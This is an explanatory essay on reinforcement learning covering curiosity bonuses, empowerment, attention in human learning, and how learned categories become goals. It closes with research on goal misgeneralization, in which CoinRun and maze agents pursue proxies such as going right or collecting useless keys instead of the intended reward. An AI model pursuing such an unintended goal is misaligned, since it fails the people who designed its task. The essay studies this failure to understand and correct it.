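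Learning progress is hard to measure. The agent has to compare its model before and after each update, and a few easy examples in a row can look like improvement. A task whose error falls only after long practice looks like noise at first, so the agent may abandon it too early. Progress can also be real but useless, as when an agent memorizes one film after another.

Rewards for progress can fade too fast as well. Bellemare and colleagues show that information gain, a common measure of progress, is at most 1/*N*, where *N* is the pseudo-count. After 100 visits, information gain is at most 0.01, while the square-root bonus is 0.1. J. Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng had proved that no bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/*n* can guarantee near-optimal behavior in every environment.

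### Predicting a random network

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoided the television's randomness by giving the agent a question that always has the same answer. A network *g* with random weights, which never learns, turns each observation into a list of numbers. A second network, *ĝ*, learns to reproduce those numbers from the observations the agent has seen. The reward is its error:

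r = ‖ ĝ(x′) − g(x′) ‖²

Suppose an agent is rewarded for its error in forecasting a coin toss, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. The best forecast is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 on every toss, so the reward never disappears. In random network distillation, a fixed random network might output 0.7 for the picture of heads and 0.2 for the picture of tails. The second network receives the picture after the coin lands, so it can learn both numbers and the reward disappears.

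This works for a coin with two sides or a television with 32 channels. Static is harder because each screen is new. The reward fades only if the second network can generalize from the static it has seen to new static.

### Empowerment

Empowerment rewards an agent for being where its actions have many distinguishable effects. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005. A common definition is

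E(s) = max I(a₁ … a_T ; s′ | s)

where *s′* is the state after *T* actions. The mutual information *I* measures how much the action sequence reveals about that state, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the sequence.

If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. A robot in the middle of a room that can move in four directions has a one-step empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves hit a wall and leave it in place, so it can reach only three states and its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

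A television that changes by itself adds nothing to an agent's empowerment, but a remote control that selects any of 32 channels adds 5 bits for as long as it works. An agent that groups all channels as "television on" gains no empowerment from choosing among them. Computing empowerment exactly also becomes impractical over long periods, since with four actions there are already more than a million ten-step sequences.

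The table compares the rewards for an agent that has watched for a long time and encodes each picture separately.

| Reward | Random switching among 32 channels | Static that never repeats | A remote that selects the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Continues | Continues | Fades |
| Visit count | Fades | Continues | Fades |
| Random network distillation | Fades | May continue | Fades |
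| Learning progress | Fades | Fades | Fades |
| Empowerment | None | None | Continues |

### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge became the main test of exploration because its rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, with deadly obstacles between them. Its first level has 24 rooms. In 2016, an agent that Bellemare and colleagues trained with pseudo-counts learned to move through 15 of them, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points. Most earlier agents had scored close to zero.

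Random network distillation then raised the average score above that of a typical human player. The table compares this method with a reward for errors in predicting the next observation and with the same learning algorithm without a bonus.

| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Venture | Private Eye | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | 1,859 | 8,666 | −3 |
| Error in predicting the next observation | 400 | 1,712 | 33 | 0 |
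| No bonus | 2,497 | 0 | 105 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 1,188 | 69,571 | 6,464 |

The agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation did worse than the one with no bonus because it kept earning the bonus from randomness in the game, a failure known as the noisy television problem. The researchers had set the game to repeat the agent's previous action at random, so near the border between two rooms the agent couldn't predict whether its next step would take it across. It went back and forth between the rooms as a result.

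The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms but rarely finished the level. The level's last room is behind two locked doors. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works once, so the agent has to leave easy doors closed even though opening them brings an immediate reward. According to Burda and colleagues, the bonus helped the agent decide whether to touch a nearby object but gave it too little reason to save keys. Once the agent had collected the rewards it knew how to get, it often kept jumping over a moving skull, perhaps because such dangerous moments were rare in its experience.

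These results needed nearly two billion frames, about a year of play at normal speed. They are also weak evidence about other games. In 2020, Ali Taïga and colleagues tested several bonuses with the same strong agent across the Atari collection. The bonuses raised scores in Montezuma's Revenge but brought no meaningful gain over ε-greedy exploration overall. Those that worked best in that game often hurt performance in easier ones.

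### Exploration in 2025 and 2026

Atari is no longer a demanding test of exploration. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score in all 57 games in 2020, using random network distillation and a novelty bonus that resets each episode. Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2021, averaged more than 43,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge. It shrank each screen to a coarse image, stored the ones it had reached, and restored the game to a promising one before exploring further. This method requires the ability to reload the game and an abstraction coarse enough to keep the list of stored images short.

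Some strong agents explore without curiosity. DreamerV3 found diamonds in Minecraft with a bonus for keeping its policy varied, which doesn't depend on whether a place is new. It also received a reward for each of the 12 items on the way, which made exploration much easier than in a game that gives no reward until the end.

Despite these successes, *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still calls robust exploration in the presence of a noisy television an open problem. It proposes a new reward for learning progress, citing evidence that people monitor their own progress when they explore. Wayfarer, the 2026 system that trains its options before the game's reward is useful, takes a different direction.

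### Curiosity in language-model training

Exploration has become a practical problem in training language models to reason, because a reward for correct answers can make them lose solutions they could once find. But novelty is hard to define for text, because two solutions can use the same method in different words. An agent that counts exact responses would treat these as different, so it has the same problem as the agent with 100 wall patterns, but with far more categories.

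In September 2025, Yuda Song, Julia Kempe and Rémi Munos proposed counting final answers instead. Thousands of different solutions to a competition problem may lead to only a handful of answers, so counts become useful again. One of their methods gives a bonus to answers that have been rare throughout training, and another discourages repeated answers within a group of attempts. They report that both improved accuracy on mathematics problems and reduced the loss of diversity.

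A model normally learns nothing under Group Relative Policy Optimization from a group of eight wrong attempts, but a bonus for rare answers could help. Suppose seven attempts give the answer 204 and one gives 17, and the reward includes a bonus of 1/√n, where *n* is the number of attempts with that answer. The bonuses are 0.38 and 1, so the attempt with 17 gets a relative score *A* of 2.65 and the others get −0.38. The model becomes less likely to repeat 204, but more likely to answer 17, which is also wrong. In this simple version, scaling down the bonus wouldn't change the relative scores, because they are divided by the group's standard deviation, which shrinks by the same factor.

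In the same month, Runpeng Dai and colleagues introduced Curiosity-Driven Exploration, which uses the model's own uncertainty. One bonus rewards responses with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model found its own words:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p over the words)

A second bonus rewards disagreement among several value estimates for the same text. Dai and colleagues report a gain of about three points on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or about one more problem out of the 30 set each year.

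Rewarding perplexity has the same problem as the noisy television, because nonsense is also improbable, and the model can generate it at any time without having to find it in the environment. The reward for correct answers has to discourage this. A bonus based on how rarely an answer has appeared avoids rewarding unusual wording, but it also gives no credit for a new method that leads to a familiar answer, even though that method may be what the model most needs to learn.

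### Rewarding an agent for organizing its knowledge

In *Agent-centric learning*, Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) argue that curiosity and ordinary empowerment still tie an agent too closely to its current environment. For example, a Minecraft agent that seeks control over its surroundings might build a fortress suited to a forest, which is no help when it moves to a desert. They propose rewarding the agent for keeping knowledge that it can easily adapt to new tasks.

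Their agent has two parts. An "executor" solves tasks with a library of skills and concepts, and a "curator" decides what to add, combine or discard. The curator's reward is the empowerment of the library *Z*:

E(Z) = max I(Z′; ω | Z) = H(Z′ | Z) − H(Z′ | Z, ω)

Here ω is a sequence of operations on the library, such as combining two skills, and *Z′* is the library that results. The first entropy *H* is high when the library can become many different libraries. The second is high when the operations have unpredictable results, so subtracting it favors knowledge that the agent can change in a controlled way. (The formula takes the maximum over ways of choosing ω.)

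Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with small programs for composing melodies.

| Library | Diversity (bits) | Unpredictability (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Up" and "down" | 2.59 | 0 | 2.59 |
| "Move" and "repeat" | 4.17 | 0 | 4.17 |
| A neural melody generator and "repeat" | 4.39 | 0.75 | 3.64 |

The second library is better because "move" covers both directions and allows more variations. The neural generator is more flexible, but small changes to its input can have unpredictable effects. These numbers are hand estimates and there were no experiments, so it is unknown whether a curator would build a useful library or whether the library would help with new tasks.

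A more basic objection is that the proposal only moves the reward rule elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues criticize intrinsic motivation partly because the agent still maximizes a single reward number, but their curator does the same. The formula for that number is fixed, as are the operations the curator can use and the measure of how different two libraries are. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the choice of operations and measure. They suggest that the agent could learn the operations, but it would then need a rule for preferring one set to another. External reward also remains, since the executor learns from it and the curator considers new programs only after they have proved useful in a task.

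Moving the rule could still make a difference. When "move", "up" and "down" serve an agent's current task equally well, task reward alone gives it no reason to keep "move" and discard the other two, but a reward for adaptable knowledge may lead it to do so. However, the agent would judge adaptability by a distance between libraries, and a poorly chosen distance could make it collect 100 variations of the same melody, much as the agent in the patterned room keeps looking at the walls.

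## How learned categories direct attention

The curious agent looked at wall patterns 2,500 times because it had a separate category for each pattern. Categories also affect agents without curiosity by determining which features get credit for a reward.

### Dividing the credit for one reward

Suppose an agent opens boxes that have a red stripe, a blue stripe or both. It predicts the reward in a box by adding up the weights of the features it sees. After opening the box, it changes the weight of each feature present by α times the prediction error δ, as the cleaning robot did when it learned to use its charger's light. Psychologists call this the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which was proposed in 1972 to explain how animals learn.

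Every box with both stripes contains a reward of 1, and α = 0.2. If the agent sees both stripes from the start, the first error is 1 and both weights rise to 0.2. The next prediction is 0.4, so the error is 0.6 and both weights rise to 0.32. They keep rising together until each reaches 0.5 and the error is zero.

A second agent first opens many boxes that have only a red stripe and also contain 1, so its weight for red is already 1 when it sees a box with both stripes. Its prediction is correct, so the error is zero and its weight for blue does not increase, however many boxes with both stripes it opens.

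Like the first agent, a third agent starts with both stripes, but it also has a category for "red and blue together" with its own weight. The three weights share the credit, and each ends at one third.

| Agent | Red | Blue | "Red and blue" | Prediction for a blue stripe alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with both stripes | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| Learns about red first | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Starts with both, has the extra category | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

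All three agents predict the reward in a two-striped box perfectly. But given a choice between a box with only a blue stripe and a guaranteed reward of 0.4, only the first agent would choose the box. Two-striped boxes can't be used to determine which agent is right, because any weights that add up to 1 fit them equally well. Until the agents open boxes with a single stripe, what each one values therefore depends on its categories and the order of its experience.

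Leon Kamin found the second agent's pattern in rats in the 1960s. Some rats learned that a noise came before an electric shock, and then heard the noise while a light was on before the shock. Other rats were trained only with the noise and light together before the shock. When the light later came on alone, the rats that had first learned about the noise showed little fear, while the others showed strong fear. Psychologists call this blocking, because what the rats knew about the noise blocked learning about the light. The effect is less dependable than textbooks suggest. In 2016 Elisa Maes and colleagues reported 15 experiments with rodents that failed to produce it.

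The Rescorla–Wagner rule explains blocking without attention. In 1975 Nicholas Mackintosh proposed that animals also learn to attend to the features that best predict reward. If attention multiplies the change in each weight, an agent that sees both stripes from the start and gives 80% of its attention to red ends with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Any two weights that add up to 1 would predict the reward equally well, so attention determines how the agent divides the credit.

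### Measuring attention while people learn

In *Reinforcement Learning in Multidimensional Environments Relies on Attention Mechanisms*, Niv, Daniel and colleagues (2015) studied people choosing among stimuli that differed in color, shape and texture, when only one of these dimensions mattered for reward. From brain scans, they concluded that a network in the frontal and parietal cortex helps select the relevant dimension, and so updates a person's representation of the task by trial and error.

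That study inferred attention indirectly, but *Dynamic Interaction between Reinforcement Learning and Attention in Multidimensional Environments* (Leong, Radulescu and colleagues, 2017) measured it while 25 people learned a similar task. On each trial, a person chose one of three columns, each containing a famous face, a famous landmark and a tool. If tools mattered in that game, the target might be the wrench, and the column containing it would bring a reward with probability 0.75 and the other two with probability 0.25. A new game began every 25 trials, usually with a different target, and a message announced the change. People found the task hard, learning an average of 11.3 games out of 25 by the strict standard of choosing the target on each of the last five trials.

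The researchers measured how long each person looked at each dimension and how strongly the person's brain activity resembled the patterns typical of faces, landmarks and tools. They combined the two measures into three attention weights, *a*, and used these in a learning model:

V = a_face v_face + a_landmark v_landmark + a_tool v_tool

v_i ← v_i + η a_i δ

The first line gives the value of a column, and the second updates the value *v* of each of its features after the outcome, with η as the learning rate. Suppose all values start at 0 and η = 0.5. A person gives faces 0.8 of their attention and each of the other dimensions 0.1, then receives a reward of 1. The face gains 0.4 and the wrench 0.05, even if the wrench was the target. On the next trial, a column with the same face has a value of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and one with the same wrench has 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so the person will probably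 choose the column with the face.

Leong and colleagues compared this model with three others, in which attention affected only choice, only learning, or neither. The model with both effects best predicted the choices of 21 of the 25 people. It also predicted choices best in the games that people failed to learn, so the result does not simply come from people staring at the target once they had found it.

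Learned values also influenced attention. People attended most to the dimension containing the most valuable feature in 61% of trials, and in 72% when their attention was most concentrated. They shifted their attention to a different dimension about eight times per game, more often after a run of trials without reward. A model based on learned feature values predicted eye movements better than models based on recent rewards or past choices.

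Because the researchers observed attention without controlling it, some other process could have driven both where people looked and what they chose. *The influence of attention and reward on the learning of stimulus-response associations* (Vartak, Jeurissen and colleagues, 2017) addressed this with a task in which attended and unattended features were equally informative about the correct response, and found that people learned only from the features they attended to.

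It can also be sensible to attend to the features one is most uncertain about, as a curious agent would, rather than to good predictors. In 1980 John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall argued that animals do this. Peter Dayan and colleagues later suggested that attention goes to good predictors during a choice and to uncertain features during learning. Leong and colleagues found they could predict choices slightly better by using separate attention weights for choice and learning. But they showed the outcome for only half a second, which left little time to measure attention during learning.

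These experiments concern how people select among categories they already have. Everyone already knew what faces and tools are, and attending to one dimension reduced 27 possible combinations to three features. Still, a learned preference for a dimension can persist after the items change. *A hierarchical reinforcement learning model explains individual differences in attentional set shifting* models a task in which people first learn that, for example, lines matter and shapes do not, and then see new stimuli for which shapes matter. If the attention weights are still 0.9 for lines and 0.1 for shapes, someone who has learned that one new shape is worth 1 and another is worth 0 will treat them as differing by only 0.1. Without attention weights, the model does not reproduce people's difficulty with this shift.

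### Planning with part of a maze

People also simplify a problem before they act. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) tested this with mazes in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*. They used the formula that Aronowitz later used, in which the value of a simplified description is the utility of the resulting plan minus a penalty for the description. In their model, a description is a subset of the maze's obstacles, and each obstacle in it adds 1 to the penalty. Each step through the maze lowers the plan's utility by 1.

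Suppose one obstacle blocks the direct route to the goal and another stands in a far corner. If the description omits the first obstacle, the agent runs into it and gets stuck. If the description includes only the first obstacle, the planner finds a detour of 12 steps, and the total is −13, with −12 for the steps and −1 for including the obstacle. Also including the second obstacle leaves the route unchanged and lowers the total to −14. The best description therefore contains only the first obstacle.

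In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes with seven obstacles per maze, then rated their awareness of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that the model included. People might simply notice whatever they pass, so a second set of mazes had obstacles that mattered for the plan but stood far from the best route. Afterward, people saw two obstacles and had to say which one had been in the maze. The model again predicted what they remembered.

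Two control groups helped separate the effects of planning from those of seeing and moving. One group looked at the same patterns for the same length of time while doing an unrelated task. The other followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along an earlier participant's route. The model still helped explain the planners' memories after the researchers accounted for what both control groups remembered. In another version of the experiment, obstacles were hidden until people moved the mouse over them, and people tended to uncover the ones the model selected.

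There is good evidence that people leave out obstacles that don't affect their plan, but how they do it is less clear. A maze with seven obstacles has 2⁷ = 128 possible descriptions, because each obstacle can be included or left out. Ho and colleagues' program made a plan with every description to find the best one. That takes far more work than planning once with the whole maze, so people must use some shortcut, which the researchers do not identify.

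The mazes also came with ready-made objects and had few possible moves. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies the same idea to driving. An overtaking driver, for example, might consider only the car being passed and overlook another car in the passing lane. The simpler plan then risks a crash, which outweighs the mental effort it saves.

### Concepts as tools for earning reward

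If people choose what to consider based on how much it helps them, perhaps they form concepts on the same basis. Kaj Sotala's *What are concepts for, and how to deal with alien concepts* (2015) describes concepts as cognitive tools for getting rewards. Suppose an action in situation 1 brings a reward, and situations 2 to 5 each allow some action that leads to situation 1. An agent would benefit from a single concept for situations 2 to 5, and this concept should be closer to situation 1 than to anything many steps away.

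Sotala's evidence comes from DeepMind's 2015 study of DQN, the Q-learning network that reached roughly human level or better on 29 of 49 Atari games. A map of its activations in Space Invaders placed screens with similar values near each other, including some that looked quite different. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a network trained to output values will tend to organize its activations by value. In the maze comparison, PPO, which is trained mainly to choose actions, grouped situations differently from DQN, although both agents earned the same reward.

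Sotala's account also covers what happens when a concept acquires a new dimension. Landowners once had little reason to ask how far upward their property extended. Once there were airplanes, people had to decide whether pilots needed permission from every landowner they flew over. According to Sotala, people chose the definition that best served what they already valued, such as convenient travel and control of their land. Similarly, a physicist who learns that location is not a fundamental concept in quantum mechanics doesn't conclude that it is safe to step out of a sixth-floor window. The fall would still hurt, so the ordinary concept of location remains useful.

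Sotala acknowledges several gaps in his explanation. People also seem to build models of their surroundings without any reward, as a network does when it learns to predict images. Curiosity leads them to form concepts, although he notes that people are curious about different subjects, which may itself reflect reward. Emotions complicate the explanation as well. He has no rigorous account of how to make an artificial agent reinterpret its concepts as safely as the physicist does, the problem that prompted the essay.

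He also believes that experience changes what people find rewarding. A child whose parents praise her for sharing her toys may go on sharing after the praise stops. If sharing itself has become rewarding, her reward rule is not fixed. But she may also keep sharing because its learned value fades slowly, or because she enjoys having grateful friends, and both explanations are compatible with a fixed rule.

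### Masha's question about dinner

Sotala holds that concepts serve rewards, and Aronowitz argues that a person's categories can also preserve values the person no longer holds. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer believes that keeping meat and dairy apart matters. But when she plans a meal, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", and she still divides her week into Shabbat and the other days.

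The question can change what Masha eats, even if she no longer cares about the rule behind it. Suppose she can choose from four dishes and would enjoy them as follows.

| | Spicy | Mild | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Dairy | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Average | 5.5 | 3 | |

Masha compares the averages of two categories and then picks the best dish in the better one. If she asks "meat or dairy?", she chooses dairy and has the spicy dairy dish, worth 5. If she asks "spicy or mild?", she has the spicy meat dish, worth 6. Someone who compared all four dishes would choose the spicy meat whatever the categories were, but the categories affect Masha's choice because she is a bounded agent and doesn't consider every option separately.

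The rival view, which Aronowitz calls "mere reflection", is that categories can be evidence of a person's values without being part of them. It extends the earlier point about machines in a hedge maze to people. A reward, beliefs about the world and the amount of computation required would together determine which categories are best, so the categories would add nothing to the person's values.

Aronowitz replies that human categories have other sources that are just as intelligible. In a 2018 study by Johannes Gerwien and Christiane von Stutterheim, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to mark a change of direction, which usually takes a new verb in French. Masha's categories come from a personal source, her former values, and no one could predict them from her current values.

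An agent with limited memory and computation may do better to let its categories lag behind its values. Otherwise, whenever Masha's values changed, she would have to work out new categories and translate her old memories into them, and reverse the process if she later changed her mind again. On the rival view, such mismatches might be errors that a better thinker would correct. Aronowitz instead concludes that categories are part of what a person values, and that Masha is ambivalent about her former religion.

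I find the first half of this argument stronger than the second.

An observer can infer someone's values from their categories only if the categories once served those values. French speakers who mark a change of direction, for example, do not necessarily care more about turning. Masha's categories did come from her values, but a critic could say they reveal only what she used to care about. Aronowitz knows of no study that has tested whether past values persist in people's current categories, although it is well established that memories often resist updating.

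Aronowitz answers that the dispute has practical consequences. Hamza cares about birds, but when he buys windows he compares single and double panes, although he knows that a visible coating does more to protect birds. On the rival view, he only needs better categories. Aronowitz thinks he is ambivalent and could instead become consistent by caring less about birds. Zaid has no particular concern for birds, but he picks up his bird-loving brother's way of dividing up the world. Aronowitz thinks this gives him some reason to start caring about birds, though she is unsure whether others will find that intuitive. An agent with a fixed reward rule has fewer options than either of them, because it can revise its categories but not its reward.

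### Categories that select their own evidence

An agent's categories affect what it does, its actions determine what it experiences, and those experiences shape its later categories and values. A mistaken value can persist for a long time in this loop.

Suppose the three agents from the first example can now choose between a box with only a red stripe, which contains 1, and a box with only a blue stripe, which contains 2. They begin with the red box and take a random action 10% of the time, so they open the blue box about once in 20 choices. Without random actions, none of them would learn that the blue box contains more. With α = 0.2, the agent that learned about red first raises its weight for blue from 0 to 0.4, 0.72, 0.98 and 1.18. It needs four tries, or about 80 choices, before it prefers the blue box. The agent that began with equal weights needs two tries, or about 40 choices.

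A missing category is harder to correct than a mistaken value. An agent that has only the category "striped box" cannot learn to prefer blue boxes, however many it opens. A neural network can learn to distinguish blue boxes from others, but only if it is trained on enough examples of both. If the agent rarely opens blue boxes, its network is less likely to learn the difference.

### When early learning hardens

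Neural networks can also fail to learn from useful evidence they already have. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defines the primacy bias as an agent's tendency to overfit its first experiences at the expense of later learning. In an extreme demonstration, an agent learning to make a simulated four-legged robot run collected 100 steps of experience, updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps alone, and then trained normally. It had still not recovered after almost a million more steps.

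Many agents store their experience in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly, which exposes them to early experience more than to recent experience. Nikishin and colleagues trained an agent with nine updates per step, instead of the usual one, and it performed poorly. They then gave its stored experience to a new copy with untrained networks. The copy learned quickly, so the data were good enough, and the original agent's main problem was that it could no longer learn from them. The researchers still expect poor behavior and poor data to reinforce each other.

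The proposed remedy is to reset the network's last layers to random weights at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. The table shows scores averaged over the middle half of the results, using the best settings for each version.

| Agent | Tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| SAC | Simulated robots, from body measurements | 501 | 656 |
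| DrQ | Simulated robots, from images | 569 | 762 |

The gains range from about 26% to 34%, although the uncertainty ranges for SAC overlap. Resets made little difference on tasks that the agent already learned reliably, and also emptying the buffer seriously hurt performance. The researchers reset only the last of five layers in SPR and the last three of seven in DrQ, and kept the earlier layers, which turn the image into features. At least part of these two agents' problem therefore lay in how they used their features, so the improvement is only indirect evidence that the categories had become hard to change.

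"Loss of plasticity" is a broader problem in which networks gradually become worse at learning, and continual backpropagation is meant to prevent it. In one test from the 2024 study of that algorithm, each task was to tell two kinds of image apart. Ordinary networks' accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear network's.

One cause is that units stop responding. A common type of unit outputs max(0, *ux*), where *x* is its input and *u* its weight. If *ux* is negative for every input, the output is always 0. Small changes in *u* then don't affect the error, so training never changes *u*. In 2023 Ghada Sokar and colleagues found that the share of inactive units grew as reinforcement learning agents trained, and that resetting those units helped.

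Large weights can also slow learning. If a unit's weight vector has length 1, a perpendicular change of 0.1 turns it by 5.7 degrees. If the length has grown to 10, the same change turns it by only 0.57 degrees, so the unit takes much longer to learn to respond to a different feature.

Remedies from 2025 address different causes. Vivek Farias and Adam Jozefiak reset a unit when it has been silent for improbably long given how often it used to respond. Hojoon Lee and colleagues keep the lengths of weights and features constant so that growing weights do not slow learning. Hongyao Tang and colleagues reduce "churn", in which learning from a few examples unintentionally changes a network's outputs for other situations. These methods are gentler than resetting whole layers, but researchers have tested them mainly by whether agents score higher or keep learning, and higher scores do not show whether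 an agent has formed better categories.

Resetting whole layers also depends on the replay buffer, because the new layers use its stored data to relearn what the old ones had learned. The method therefore would not suit Oak Lab's planned agents, which are supposed to learn without stored data.

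## How learned categories become goals

Learned categories determine which features get credit for a reward and, in an agent that plans ahead, what it can plan to bring about.

### From a bite of cake to a plan

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed an account of how learned categories become goals in people and in any AI designed like a human brain. In his account, one part of the brain learns from scratch, and another part, which the genome specifies in detail, produces the reward signal. Suppose someone tries prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake, for the first time.

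1. The person's world model already contains concepts such as "cake" and "bakery", which the brain learned largely by predicting what it would see, hear and taste next.
2. Sugar reaches the tongue, and the innate circuits produce a reward signal.
3. The concepts active at that moment gain value. The person is thinking about eating this cake, so that concept gets most of the credit.
4. The next day, the person thinks of walking to the bakery. The thought includes eating the cake, so it is attractive, and the person goes.

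The plan aims at the cake, and the person need not think about reward at all.

Credit can also go to the wrong concept, depending on timing. If a stranger punches a man in the back while the man is thinking about last night's television show, he does not usually come to dread the show. Byrnes thinks this is because the man's attention moves to the pain before his brain assigns credit. Some concepts can't get credit for some outcomes. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that precedes a shock and to feel sick at a taste that precedes nausea, but not to freeze at a taste or feel sick at a sound. Byrnes suggests that the part of the brain that predicts nausea may receive signals about taste but not about sound.

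In this account, people judge a plan by the value they currently attach to the concepts in it, which may differ from the reward the plan would bring. For example, Byrnes has never taken cocaine. He knows it would give him intense feelings, but he feels indifferent when he thinks about taking it, because reading about a drug doesn't train the brain's value estimates the way taking it does.

Kaj Sotala proposed a similar definition of human values in 2016. He argued that the standard concept of a preference was not enough, and defined values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function through context-dependent emotional coloring. For example, someone who feels sick may find even the thought of cake unpleasant. Both proposals combine existing research with speculation, and Byrnes calls his picture of the brain a conjecture.

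### Wanting something without a concept for it

Byrnes concludes that nobody can like or dislike a pattern they have never conceived of. The pattern might be rewarding if they came across it, but they can't make a plan to bring it about.

Suppose the cleaning robot also gets a reward of 50 for stopping on one of the hallway's 25 tiles, but its categories distinguish only between rooms. If it stops on a random tile, it earns the reward once in 25 visits on average, so the value it learns for stopping in the hallway approaches 2. The reward has therefore given it the goal of stopping in the hallway. It can't plan to stop on the rewarded tile, although that would earn 25 times as much.

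One reader objected that someone who enjoys two species of cat would probably enjoy a third, and so must have liked the third species all along. Byrnes replied that before hearing of the third species, the person neither liked nor disliked it, but would have liked it if they had thought of it. Similarly, few people would say they already liked their partner a year before they met.

The objection does show that having a concept can be a matter of degree. A neural network assigns a value to any combination of its features, even one it has never encountered. An agent can also come across a rewarding pattern while pursuing a broader goal, such as visiting places it hasn't seen. Byrnes's claim is therefore more convincing as a limit on what an agent can deliberately aim for than on what it may find.

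If value attaches to concepts, the same outcome can also seem better or worse depending on how a person thinks of it. Byrnes imagines a prize of five lovely plates (A), the same five plus ten ugly ones (B), or five ordinary plates (C). Someone might prefer B to A because it includes more plates, C to B because its average quality is higher, and A to C for the same reason. Nobody has run this exact experiment, but if people do choose this way, their preferences violate the transitivity axiom. Learning from a single reward could then produce preferences that no Markov reward can represent.

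### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration of a wrong learned goal used CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, must get past enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and 0 for everything else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

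In tests after training, the coin was in a random place that the agents could reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The reward rule was correct and had not changed. During training, however, going right had always led to the coin, so the rewards the agents received did not distinguish the goal of getting the coin from the goal of going right.

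The researchers call this goal misgeneralization. They found it in three other games as well.

| Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

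The yellow gem case differs because the training reward did not determine whether color or shape mattered. The agent's choice came from how it learned to represent the line. In the keys case, the agent learned to pursue keys as a useful step toward the reward, but it also pursued keys it had no use for. It sometimes even tried to collect the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen.

Langosco and colleagues also found that one reward had produced two different wrong goals in the same CoinRun agent. Its policy had learned to move right, while its value function had learned that being at the wall at the end of the level was good. Across 950 images, the value function's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no clear difference. When the researchers let the agent walk through the end wall, the estimated value peaked just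 before the wall, but the agent went through all 114 times it got there.

This result does not contradict Byrnes's account, because the agent's algorithm, PPO, uses the value function only to train the policy. An agent that planned with this value function would presumably have stopped at the wall.

### How much variety an agent needs

In further runs, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *coinrun videos*, a collection of recordings, shows an agent that was trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level and then collected it wherever it was.

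A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent trained in the original way still got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. This figure overstates how well the agent learned to seek the coin, because the coin is often on its route. A baseline agent got it in 55.50% of levels, only 3.6 percentage points fewer. A method designed to correct the wrong goal raised the figure to 65.42%, which more than doubled the margin over the baseline, but the agent still missed the coin in about a third of levels.

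A small amount of variety in the training levels is not always enough. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and the coin is at the end in 99% of training levels. An agent that always goes to the end averages at least 0.99, while a perfect agent averages 1. If training stops within 0.02 of the best possible score, it could produce either agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves more generally that ordinary training can produce an agent with the wrong goal whenever the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the training's margin of error.

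The proposed remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's return. An agent that runs past the coin has a regret of 1 in levels where it forfeits the whole reward by doing so, so the training program presents those levels repeatedly. In the ideal case, an agent trained this way performs nearly as well as possible on any mixture of the available levels.

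Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. When trained on randomly chosen levels, the mouse learned the wrong goal in two kinds of maze unless about 10% of the levels distinguished the goals. In the third, 1% was enough. The best regret-based method worked in all three even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. However, it used the exact best return for each level, which a designer usually doesn't know. When the program had to estimate that return, the same method did worse than random selection in the maze with keys and chests. The approach also works only if the reward is correct in the rare levels that distinguish the goals and the program can find or create those levels.

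Language models may carry over misleading associations from pretraining. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed a language model agent in grid worlds. When the agent had to fetch a key and unlock a door to reach its goal, it succeeded every time. But objects that looked like goals and served no purpose also systematically influenced its behavior. The researchers conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with the task in its instructions.

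### A wrong goal or a simple failure

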